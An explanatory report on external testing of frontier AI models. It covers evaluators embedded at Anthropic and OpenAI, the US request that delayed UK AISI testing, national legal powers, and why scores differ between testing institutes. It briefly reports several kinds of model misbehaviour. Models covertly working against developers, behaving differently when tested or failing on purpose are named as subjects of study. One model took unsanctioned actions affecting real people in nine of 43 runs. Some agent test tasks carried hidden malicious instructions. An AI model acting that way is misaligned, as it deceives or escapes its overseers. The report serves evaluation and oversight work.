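Access to internal records lets testers assess the company as well as the model. METR had this kind of access during its pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

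METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its assessment. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. This material let METR check the company's reasoning as well as its conclusions.

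METR later reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A tester who could only send queries would have struggled to reach the second conclusion, because much of the evidence about automated research is inside the company.

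### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, some independent evaluators have worked inside the companies they assess. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, but evaluators could see that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

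Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. It can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that it cannot veto publication.

A developer with the right to redact can still remove a great deal. Three weeks after the announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the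 redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models could work covertly against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
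- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. The two also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a research organisation, has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, including how well they detect deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

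OpenAI decides what to give outside assessors based on what each assessment needs. This can include checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its terms with OpenAI. Under these terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to delay publication.

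The rule on staff conversations is stricter. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called the right to explain such limits essential to the arrangement.

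In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. By 4 December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits could prevent Apollo from answering its main questions definitively.

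Some critics doubt that even generous access makes an evaluator an effective check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its assessments, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free usage.

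Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. METR can publish an unfavourable finding, which may embarrass Anthropic, but it cannot stop a release or force the company to continue the arrangement. AISI, though a government body, has much the same problem when it relies on voluntary access.

### What a single test can miss

Testers usually have far less time with a model than its future users will. The institutes warned in 2024 that users would probably find better ways to improve Sonnet's performance and get round its safeguards. They had also spent much less on running the models than paying people to do the tasks would have cost, so a determined user could afford more attempts. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with a forthcoming OpenAI model, according to *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation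 Time*. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

The model may also change after the test. New safeguards could make it safer than the version tested, and further training could make it more capable. The institutes that tested one version of o1 made no claims about other versions, and they noted that a version better at using tools might score higher. A result is therefore most useful when testers identify the exact version they tested and repeat the important tests on the version customers get.

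Testing just before release comes too late to prevent harm during development, such as the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that companies often use a model internally long before they release it. The risk during that period depends partly on how well they monitor the model and respond to warning signs. OpenAI's new assessments cover training and internal use, which is an improvement on tests that begin when the model is nearly finished.

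A model may also behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. Apollo and OpenAI found in earlier joint work that awareness of evaluation and oversight affected models' behaviour. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act elsewhere, and a model could hide a dangerous ability by failing on purpose. More realistic scenarios make a test harder to recognise, but testers can't be sure that a model hasn't noticed. Training records help because a model can't change them by behaving well in a test. Apollo plans to use such records at OpenAI to check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers.

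## Which government gets to test a model first, and who decides?

Developers decide which outsiders may test their unreleased models. In 2026 the US government began to decide too, because most of the leading developers are American and it can limit what they share abroad. In September, AISI, which had tested more frontier models than almost any other government body, found that its access depended on both the developers and the US government.

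### How AISI lost early access

The US government had already restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described the effect as a ban on foreign users. The Commerce Department had warned that people could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic suspended access to both models, apologised to its customers, and later restored the service. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

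On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to it (*System Card*, 2026). AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

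METR, a private nonprofit, was one of the American organisations that did get access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and had ten business days with it (METR, 2026). OpenAI let AISI test its Astra model, which OpenAI released on 3 September and classified as having a "critical" level of hacking ability. So in the same week, AISI had tested OpenAI's most advanced model but not Anthropic's.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed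 the report to Bloomberg.

Two later articles, Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) and Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), say Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 because of the White House request. But Anthropic had released that model more than three weeks before Politico reported the request. An earlier request may have gone unreported, since a senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The official's statement is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra, unless American testers had finished with Astra first.

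### What each side said

The official gave Politico two reasons: the developers were American companies, and the White House wanted to be sure that US systems were secure before partners got the models. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, also gave the security reason. President Trump made a broader objection, reported by Kommersant, that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Unlike the security argument, which supports a delay, his objection would support keeping foreign testers out for good.

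Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither company objected to the request, according to Kommersant's account of Politico's reporting.

After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK pre-release testing, the Cabinet Office said publicly that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model. Officials were more worried in private. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cited a Financial Times report of concern in Whitehall and at AISI, and Kelly wrote of fears that US developers were becoming "protectionist".

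The US government could have cited AISI's own testing incident in July as a reason for caution, but the incident is not among the reported American reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that in nine of 43 test runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, though AISI (2026) said that no real-world harm resulted. The incident is a reason to ask any tester about containment, but a weak reason to prefer American testers, because US developers had reported similar failures.

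### What access AISI has had since October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and that AISI could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, called this a softer stance on international safety work. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Neither government appears to have published any terms, so it is unclear whether American testers still go first or whether the White House could renew the request without notice.

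The best public evidence that access resumed came with Anthropic's next major release, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) on 9 November, four weeks after the reported reversal. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, Anthropic's name for a model card, and lists a section on AISI's testing among the alignment evaluations. AISI must therefore have had some access to the model by then. The section's placement suggests that AISI tested the model's behaviour, but it does not show whether AISI also ran hacking tests, which bear more directly on Washington's stated worry.

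AISI may also have started later than American testers. METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, the day before Politico reported the White House request, so it had reached its first conclusions nearly seven weeks before release. If AISI had to wait for the reversal, it had at most about four weeks with the model before release.

There is less evidence about AISI's access to models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI's December article on monitoring drew on pre-release tests, but some of those may have taken place before the dispute. The Telegraph's report is evidence that the White House now permits access to these companies' models, but not that AISI has received each new one.

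### What the law allows in four places

None of the four governments below has a legal right to test every frontier model before release. China comes closest for services aimed at its own public, but its tests mostly concern the content of a model's output.

| Place | Basis for testing | Before release | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Executive order of 2 June 2026 and a voluntary framework for hacking tests | The government invites developers to take part | The framework creates no duty to take part |
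| UK | Agreements between AISI and developers | Developers may lend AISI their models | AISI cannot compel them |
| EU | AI Act, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | The power to evaluate mostly begins when a model reaches the EU market | Fines, and limits on selling the model in the EU |
| China | Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Providers assess and file services that could influence public opinion | The provider may not lawfully offer the service to the mainland public |

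#### The United States

The White House completed its framework for testing models' hacking abilities by early August, as the June order had required. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, stressed that the government was inviting developers to take part and could not compel them. The framework covers offensive cyber ability, a narrower range than AISI tests.

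The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is also voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Butcher described it as self-regulation, in keeping with Trump's view that American developers should largely police themselves. Reuters reported the first deadlines on 3 December. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. These deadlines cover companies' checks on themselves, and an auditor's review of a company's controls does not replace a government test of a model. The president's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, even though the accord is voluntary.

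The US government's strongest power is over distribution. A developer may be free to decline an American test, but the June restrictions showed that the Commerce Department could stop it from serving customers abroad. A company that expects to need the department's goodwill has a strong reason to agree to White House requests. This may be why the September request worked without a published order.

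#### The United Kingdom

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it needs developers' consent to test their models. In October, Narayan was planning to amend a cybersecurity bill to tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. A bank or power company might then have to report an attack by an AI model, but the model's developer would still have no duty to let AISI test it.

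The UK could try to legislate for work done on its soil. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and the Telegraph listed it with Anthropic and OpenAI as a company whose models Washington had allowed AISI to see again. A British testing law could reach DeepMind's London operations, but Google could move sensitive work elsewhere, and the law would not cover a model that Anthropic trains and keeps in the US.

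#### The European Union

The EU has the strongest formal powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance with the law. It may also evaluate one to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after the Act's scientific panel raises an alert. The Office can require access to the model through an API, which lets software send it queries, or other means, including the source code. It may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

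A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. But the Office started with much less testing experience than AISI.

Article 2(8) is the main obstacle to using these powers on an unreleased model. It exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market. A developer could cite this exemption if the Commission asked for a model the developer had not yet offered to anyone in the EU.

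According to the Act's preamble, the duties for general-purpose models do not apply to a developer's own model used purely for internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that relied on an unreleased model to run a product for European customers would have trouble meeting those conditions. The Commission could argue that it already has authority over such a model, though no court has yet ruled on this reading.

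The Commission can at least learn about some models early. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice also send the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release it. Neither duty gives testers time with the model before customers can use it.

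#### China

China's measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public on the mainland and exempt developers that research or use a model without offering it to that public. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials have treated both steps as prerequisites for launching a large language model to the public.

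In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document on how to test models. The provider prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90%. The model must also decline at least 95% of a sample from a separate set of questions that it should refuse. Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as threats to state power, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and invasions of privacy, so a model could easily pass and still be very good at breaking into computers.

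Some experts in China want tests closer to AISI's. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. Qiao is at Renmin University, Zeng at Beijing's AI safety institute and Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge. They wrote the report for a programme of the World Internet Conference, not on behalf of the Chinese government.

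### Why most countries need two permissions

A country with no frontier developer has little legal power over a model before release. The model is on the developer's servers, usually in another country, and is not yet for sale. The country's regulators can set conditions for entering their market, but these matter only once the developer wants to sell there. Until then, the country's testing institute has to ask for access, and the developer may refuse because it is short of time, worried about leaks or not interested in a small market.

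The developer's own government can then block testing that the developer has agreed to. Anthropic had willingly worked with AISI on earlier models before the September request cut AISI off. Permission from Washington would not have been enough on its own, because AISI still needed each company to hand over its models after the reported reversal.

The UK got its access back because it had leverage, including a close intelligence relationship with the US, an institute whose findings developers use, and a minister with access to the White House. Few other countries could have done the same. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called the first Claude Mythos "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers", but the UK was the only foreign government that got to assess it.

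Many governments could do little with permission to test a model. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found most of them weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how models are deployed, or for reporting incidents and near misses. Even with permission, governments without their own testers would need other countries' results.

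Models with published weights are an exception, because any institute can download and test them without asking anyone. The US institute did this with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. But this testing happens after release, when it is too late to ask the developer to hold the model back.

### Testing in turn or at the same time

This example uses invented figures. Suppose institutes in three countries each need two weeks to test a new model. Institute A is in the developer's home country, and B and C are in allied countries. Times in the table are in weeks after the developer first hands over the model.

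| Arrangement | A finishes | B finishes | C finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 6 |
| A first, then B and C together | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 4 |
| A gets a one-week head start | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 3 |
| All at the same time | Week 2 | Week 2 | Week 2 |

If each institute needs two weeks, ten institutes would take 20 weeks to test a model in turn and two weeks to test it in parallel. If three institutes test in turn, starting three weeks before release, and the developer does not wait for them, the second will be only halfway through when customers get the model, and the third will start a week later. If the three test in parallel, they will all finish with a week left for the developer to fix what they found.

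Two weeks is realistic for a short test. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and used its access to run a few extra tests. An institute that had to gather all of its information itself would probably want longer.

A six-week (42-day) queue is longer than three of the four gaps between Anthropic's releases from late June to early November 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated 30 June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The gaps were 24, 39, 21 and 48 days, an average of 33.

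The institutes would not fall further behind with each release, because A could start on the next model while B tested the last one. Each institute would spend 14 of every 33 days on Anthropic's models. They would also have to cover OpenAI, Google and others, but they could skip less important releases. Testing in turn could work if developers were willing to hold every important model for six weeks. Developers have commercial reasons not to, so C's results would usually arrive after release.

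Starting earlier would help, but it would make the results less accurate. METR's work on Mythos 5.2 suggests that a testable version existed at least 47 days before release, long enough for a six-week queue. But METR had an early version, and the developer might have a newer one by the time C got its turn. C would then have to choose between testing an outdated model and testing a different version from the one A and B tested.

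### Should the home country go first?

The American case for testing models first is strongest for models that can hack. A model that can find unknown flaws in software helps whoever gets it first, whether to repair the flaws or to exploit them. If US agencies and companies get the model a few weeks before anyone else, they can use that time to fix their own systems. Each extra group of users also adds accounts that an enemy could steal and tests that could go wrong.

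Letting AISI test a model, however, is very different from releasing it to the British public. A tester can send queries to a model on the developer's servers without holding a copy. If AISI finds a flaw in widely used software, fixing it helps Americans too, because both countries run much of the same software. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping AISI out removes only a small part of the risk of theft, because the most valuable target is at the company.

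The security argument also applies only partly to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released the same model to the public on 1 September as Fable 5.1, with stronger safeguards. AISI could then have tested those safeguards like any other customer, but it lost the chance to find weaknesses before the public had the model, and to see what the model could do with looser safeguards. AISI had found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 in time for OpenAI to fix them. American users would have benefited from a similar check on Fable.

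When three institutes test a model simultaneously, they may spend the same fortnight finding the same flaw, and the developer has to answer three sets of questions at once. If they test in turn, the second institute can skip what the first has settled and look for what the first missed. This requires the first institute to share its results, but part of the American work is classified. The security case for parallel testing also weakens as more countries join, because some institutes will protect a model less well than others. A government could reasonably give early access to two or three allies with a good record on security and refuse it to others.

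American priority is easiest to justify as a short head start, with a fixed end, for models that are unusually good at hacking. In the illustration, a one-week head start delays the allied results by a week, but they are still ready in time for a release in week three. The request that Politico reported had no known time limit and covered new models in general. AISI could have planned around a week's delay, but not around a test of unknown length whose results it might never see.

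## Can tests run in different countries give comparable results?

A country can confidently rely on another's test results only if institutes in different countries would get similar results from the same test. Members of the Network tested this in three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. After they compared their code, their results agreed closely on simple questions with fixed answers. They found it much harder to standardise judgements of whether a model had behaved safely, especially when it acted as an agent or worked in a language such as Telugu or Kiswahili.

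*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) looked for a later published exercise and found none. The public evidence is therefore older than the agents that broke into real systems in 2026.

| Exercise | Models tested | Tasks | Languages | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual questions | 14, on one benchmark | Reading scores for the same model ranged from 73 to 83 |
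| Language exercise, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm, plus hacking tests | 10 | Acceptable responses averaged 85% for one model and 74% for the other |
| Agent exercise, July 2025 | Four unnamed models, two in each half | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks, plus 119 hacking tasks | 9 | Safe behaviour on fraud and leaks averaged 46% for one model and 23% for the other |

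### The pilot: one model, three sets of scores

The pilot is the most direct comparison, because the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same model. They used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and picked easy ones because they wanted to study the testing process.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9%, the UK at 94.8% and the US at 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that the teams shared their code and logs and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how many tokens, or fragments of words, the model could use while reasoning. Once these settings were aligned, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which showed that a fault in the test had lowered its first result by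 about six points.

The gap on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, had a different cause. The institutes had deliberately written different prompts to see how much the prompts affected the results.

| Institute | Worked examples in the prompt | Instructions | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| US | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

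F1 combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. The American team had spent extra time improving its prompt for this benchmark. All three scores could be right, since the British one estimates what the model does with little help and the American one estimates what it can do with skilled help. Debugging would not remove that difference, so the institutes would have to agree beforehand on which of the two to measure. The Network suggested that testers register their plans before starting.

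Only the US institute ran the multilingual benchmark. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute gave it worked examples with English reasoning for questions in every language, so part of the gap may have come from the test.

### The language and agent exercises

After the pilot, the lead institutes ran most of the tests, while the others translated tasks, checked the scoring and analysed results. The later exercises therefore provide more evidence about translation and grading than about whether two institutes testing independently would get the same score.

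*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the language exercise. Singapore ran the tests in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones, with slightly different computing set-ups. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Another language model labelled each response acceptable or unacceptable, and human reviewers checked the labels.

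Both models scored within about 10 to 15 points of their English results in every language. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, with acceptable responses falling to about 50% for at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, one model scored about 14 points lower in English than in its best other language.

The other half of the exercise tested hacking, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described in February 2025. The UK tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, and on a French benchmark of about 13,000 prompts, allowing ten attempts at each. The institutes agreed on prompts and software before they began, so they avoided much of the reconciling they had done after the pilot.

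The Network released the first results of the agent exercise at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later described the exercise in detail in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. In the half on fraud and data leaks, some tasks were direct requests to do something harmful. Others were innocent jobs with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page the agent would read. Still others were ordinary requests that the agent could easily handle carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The tools were simulated, so the agent could not send real money or messages.

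The larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. These rates are far below those in the language exercise, where the models only had to answer questions. But the models and tasks were different, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

In the hacking half of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open-weight models, called E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They started from a common baseline and changed one setting at a time.

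### How much do the settings matter?

The choice of benchmark affected scores the most. Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench. If two institutes reported a "hacking score" from different benchmarks, their results could not be meaningfully compared.

#### Prompts and tools

Instructions to reason step by step did not help. Model E's Intercode score fell to about 62%, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% with one prompt and 50.8% with another. These drops may be due to chance, because a statistical analysis of all the variations together found no significant effect from the prompt. In the pilot, the highest reading score came with a reasoning prompt, so testers cannot assume that a prompt that helps in one test will help in another.

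The teams also removed either the agents' tool for running Python programs or the one for typing commands. The agents usually found a way around this, for example by running Python from the command line. Scores fell only slightly, but the workarounds used many more tokens. Without the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. An institute with a tighter token limit might have recorded much lower scores and wrongly attributed them to the model's abilities.

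#### Attempts and computing budget

Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes because the model tended to repeat itself. Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might make better use of a larger budget. The Network's later guide to testing cites AISI work in which larger budgets raised success rates on hacking tasks.

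A model's score depends on how many times it attempts each task and how the institute combines the results. On about half of the Intercode tasks, the same model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. If a model solves a task three times out of ten, an institute that averages the attempts counts 30%, while one using Pass@10 counts a full success. The two institutes could report very different scores from identical logs. Running five attempts noticeably reduced the uncertainty in the score, but going from five to ten reduced it only a little more.

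#### Sampling settings

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried a wider range of actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F hardly changed, perhaps because other settings stopped it from choosing unlikely tokens. In the half of the testing that covered fraud and leaks, the Korean institute ran the larger model at 11 temperatures between 0 and 1 and found no significant difference. Using the same temperature for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since it can lower one model's score with little effect on another's.

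The published accounts disagree about which model was the sensitive one. The detailed analysis names Model E, but the list of key findings and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* both name Model F. The detailed analysis is more convincing because it includes the scores and a plausible explanation. Someone probably swapped the labels. Readers can spot the discrepancy only because the Network published the full analysis.

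#### Faults in the test environment

One Intercode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment faults, such as missing files or blocked downloads, in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. A more capable agent might have got past many of them. Still, two institutes could run the same tasks with the same settings and get different scores because only one had a working internet connection.

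### Translation and judgement

#### When a translated task is no longer the same task

A literal translation can test something different from the original. Canada's reviewers translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the responses by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to breach the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the request was legal in Canada because the copyright had expired there in 2016.

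Adapting tasks to local life makes them more realistic but less alike. For the Hindi tests, translators replaced Kenya's M-Pesa payment service with India's Airtel Money. This was sensible, but a model may know more about one service than the other. When testing agents, testers also have to decide which parts of the code to translate. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the tool's records, the agent fails for reasons unrelated to safety.

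Poor language skills can also make a model look safe. The smaller model in the agent exercise scored about eight points better on data leaks in Farsi than in English. Canada's team concluded that the model was often too clumsy in Farsi to carry out the harmful instruction, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

#### Automated judges

Institutes use models as judges because people cannot read every response in a large test. In the language exercise, the judge's ratings differed from those of human reviewers in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Often the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help anyway, and the judge had rated the response as safe because of the warning.

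Agents were harder to judge. The two judge models disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than people. Because the size and direction of the error vary by language, an institute can't correct for it by taking a fixed amount off every score.

Adan and colleagues pointed out that the tools worked worst in the languages of the countries that had the least control over the tools. The Network has no Indian member, and Kenya's institute reviewed the Kiswahili results using scoring tools designed in Singapore. The records contain no evidence that this division of work caused the errors, but the people best placed to notice the errors had little power to change the tools.

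#### Human reviewers

Human reviewers in the agent exercise also disagreed. They had to decide whether it was safe to send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website was always harmful. Some gave nearly every case a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to mark cases "not applicable".

Even the English baseline is uncertain. In the agent exercise, Canada's section gives the larger model an English pass rate of 57%, while the French section gives 60%. Neither team explains the difference. They may have treated the "not applicable" cases differently.

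The results of the language exercise are somewhat reassuring. When reviewers marked an English response differently from its counterpart in another language, more than 80% of the mismatches came from real differences between the responses. For the agent exercise, Singapore kept the automated verdicts off the main review sheet so that they would not influence the reviewers. But most languages in the language exercise had few reviewers, and both exercises took their main safety results from a single run in each language.

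### How large does a gap have to be?

Suppose two institutes each give the same model 100 independent tasks of the same type. One finds that it succeeds on 62% and the other on 54%. Chance alone could easily produce this eight-point gap.

The standard error of the difference depends on both success rates and the number of tasks:

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100 + 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

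A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, so it runs from about −6 to +22 points. The institutes' methods might make no difference, or they might produce a gap of 20 points. If the success rates stayed at 62% and 54%, each institute would need to run about 290 tasks for the interval to exclude zero.

Two tests with 290 tasks each would detect a true gap of eight points only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take nearly 600 tasks each. Two institutes that both scored about 58% would each need roughly 750 tasks to show that their true rates were within five points of each other. The agent exercise had 156 fraud and leak tasks in each language, too few to reliably detect or rule out differences of this size.

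It helps a great deal to run identical tasks and compare them pair by pair. Suppose both institutes use the same 100 tasks and get these results:

| | Second institute: success | Second institute: failure |
|---|---|---|
| First institute: success | 52 | 10 |
| First institute: failure | 2 | 36 |

The scores are still 62% and 54%, but the institutes agree on 88 of the 100 tasks, so the whole gap comes from the other 12. Ten of those were passed only in the first institute's test and two only in the second's. The standard error falls to √(12 − 8² ÷ 100) ÷ 100, or about 3.4 points, and the interval shrinks to between about 1 and 15 points. The same number of tasks now gives fair evidence of a real difference.

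Pairing works because hard tasks tend to be hard for both institutes. When each institute draws its own tasks, one may get a harder set by chance, which adds to the uncertainty. Pairing also gives staff 12 specific transcripts to read. They might find that the second institute's software had cut off the answer in most of the ten cases, much as the pilot teams found with GSM8K.

Because the model's output is partly random, an institute that ran the same task twice would sometimes get different results, as the mixed results on Intercode show. Each institute therefore needs to repeat the tasks to learn how much disagreement to expect by chance. Testers learn more about 100 tasks by attempting each one ten times, but those attempts do not count as 1,000 independent tasks.

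### What the Network asks testers to do

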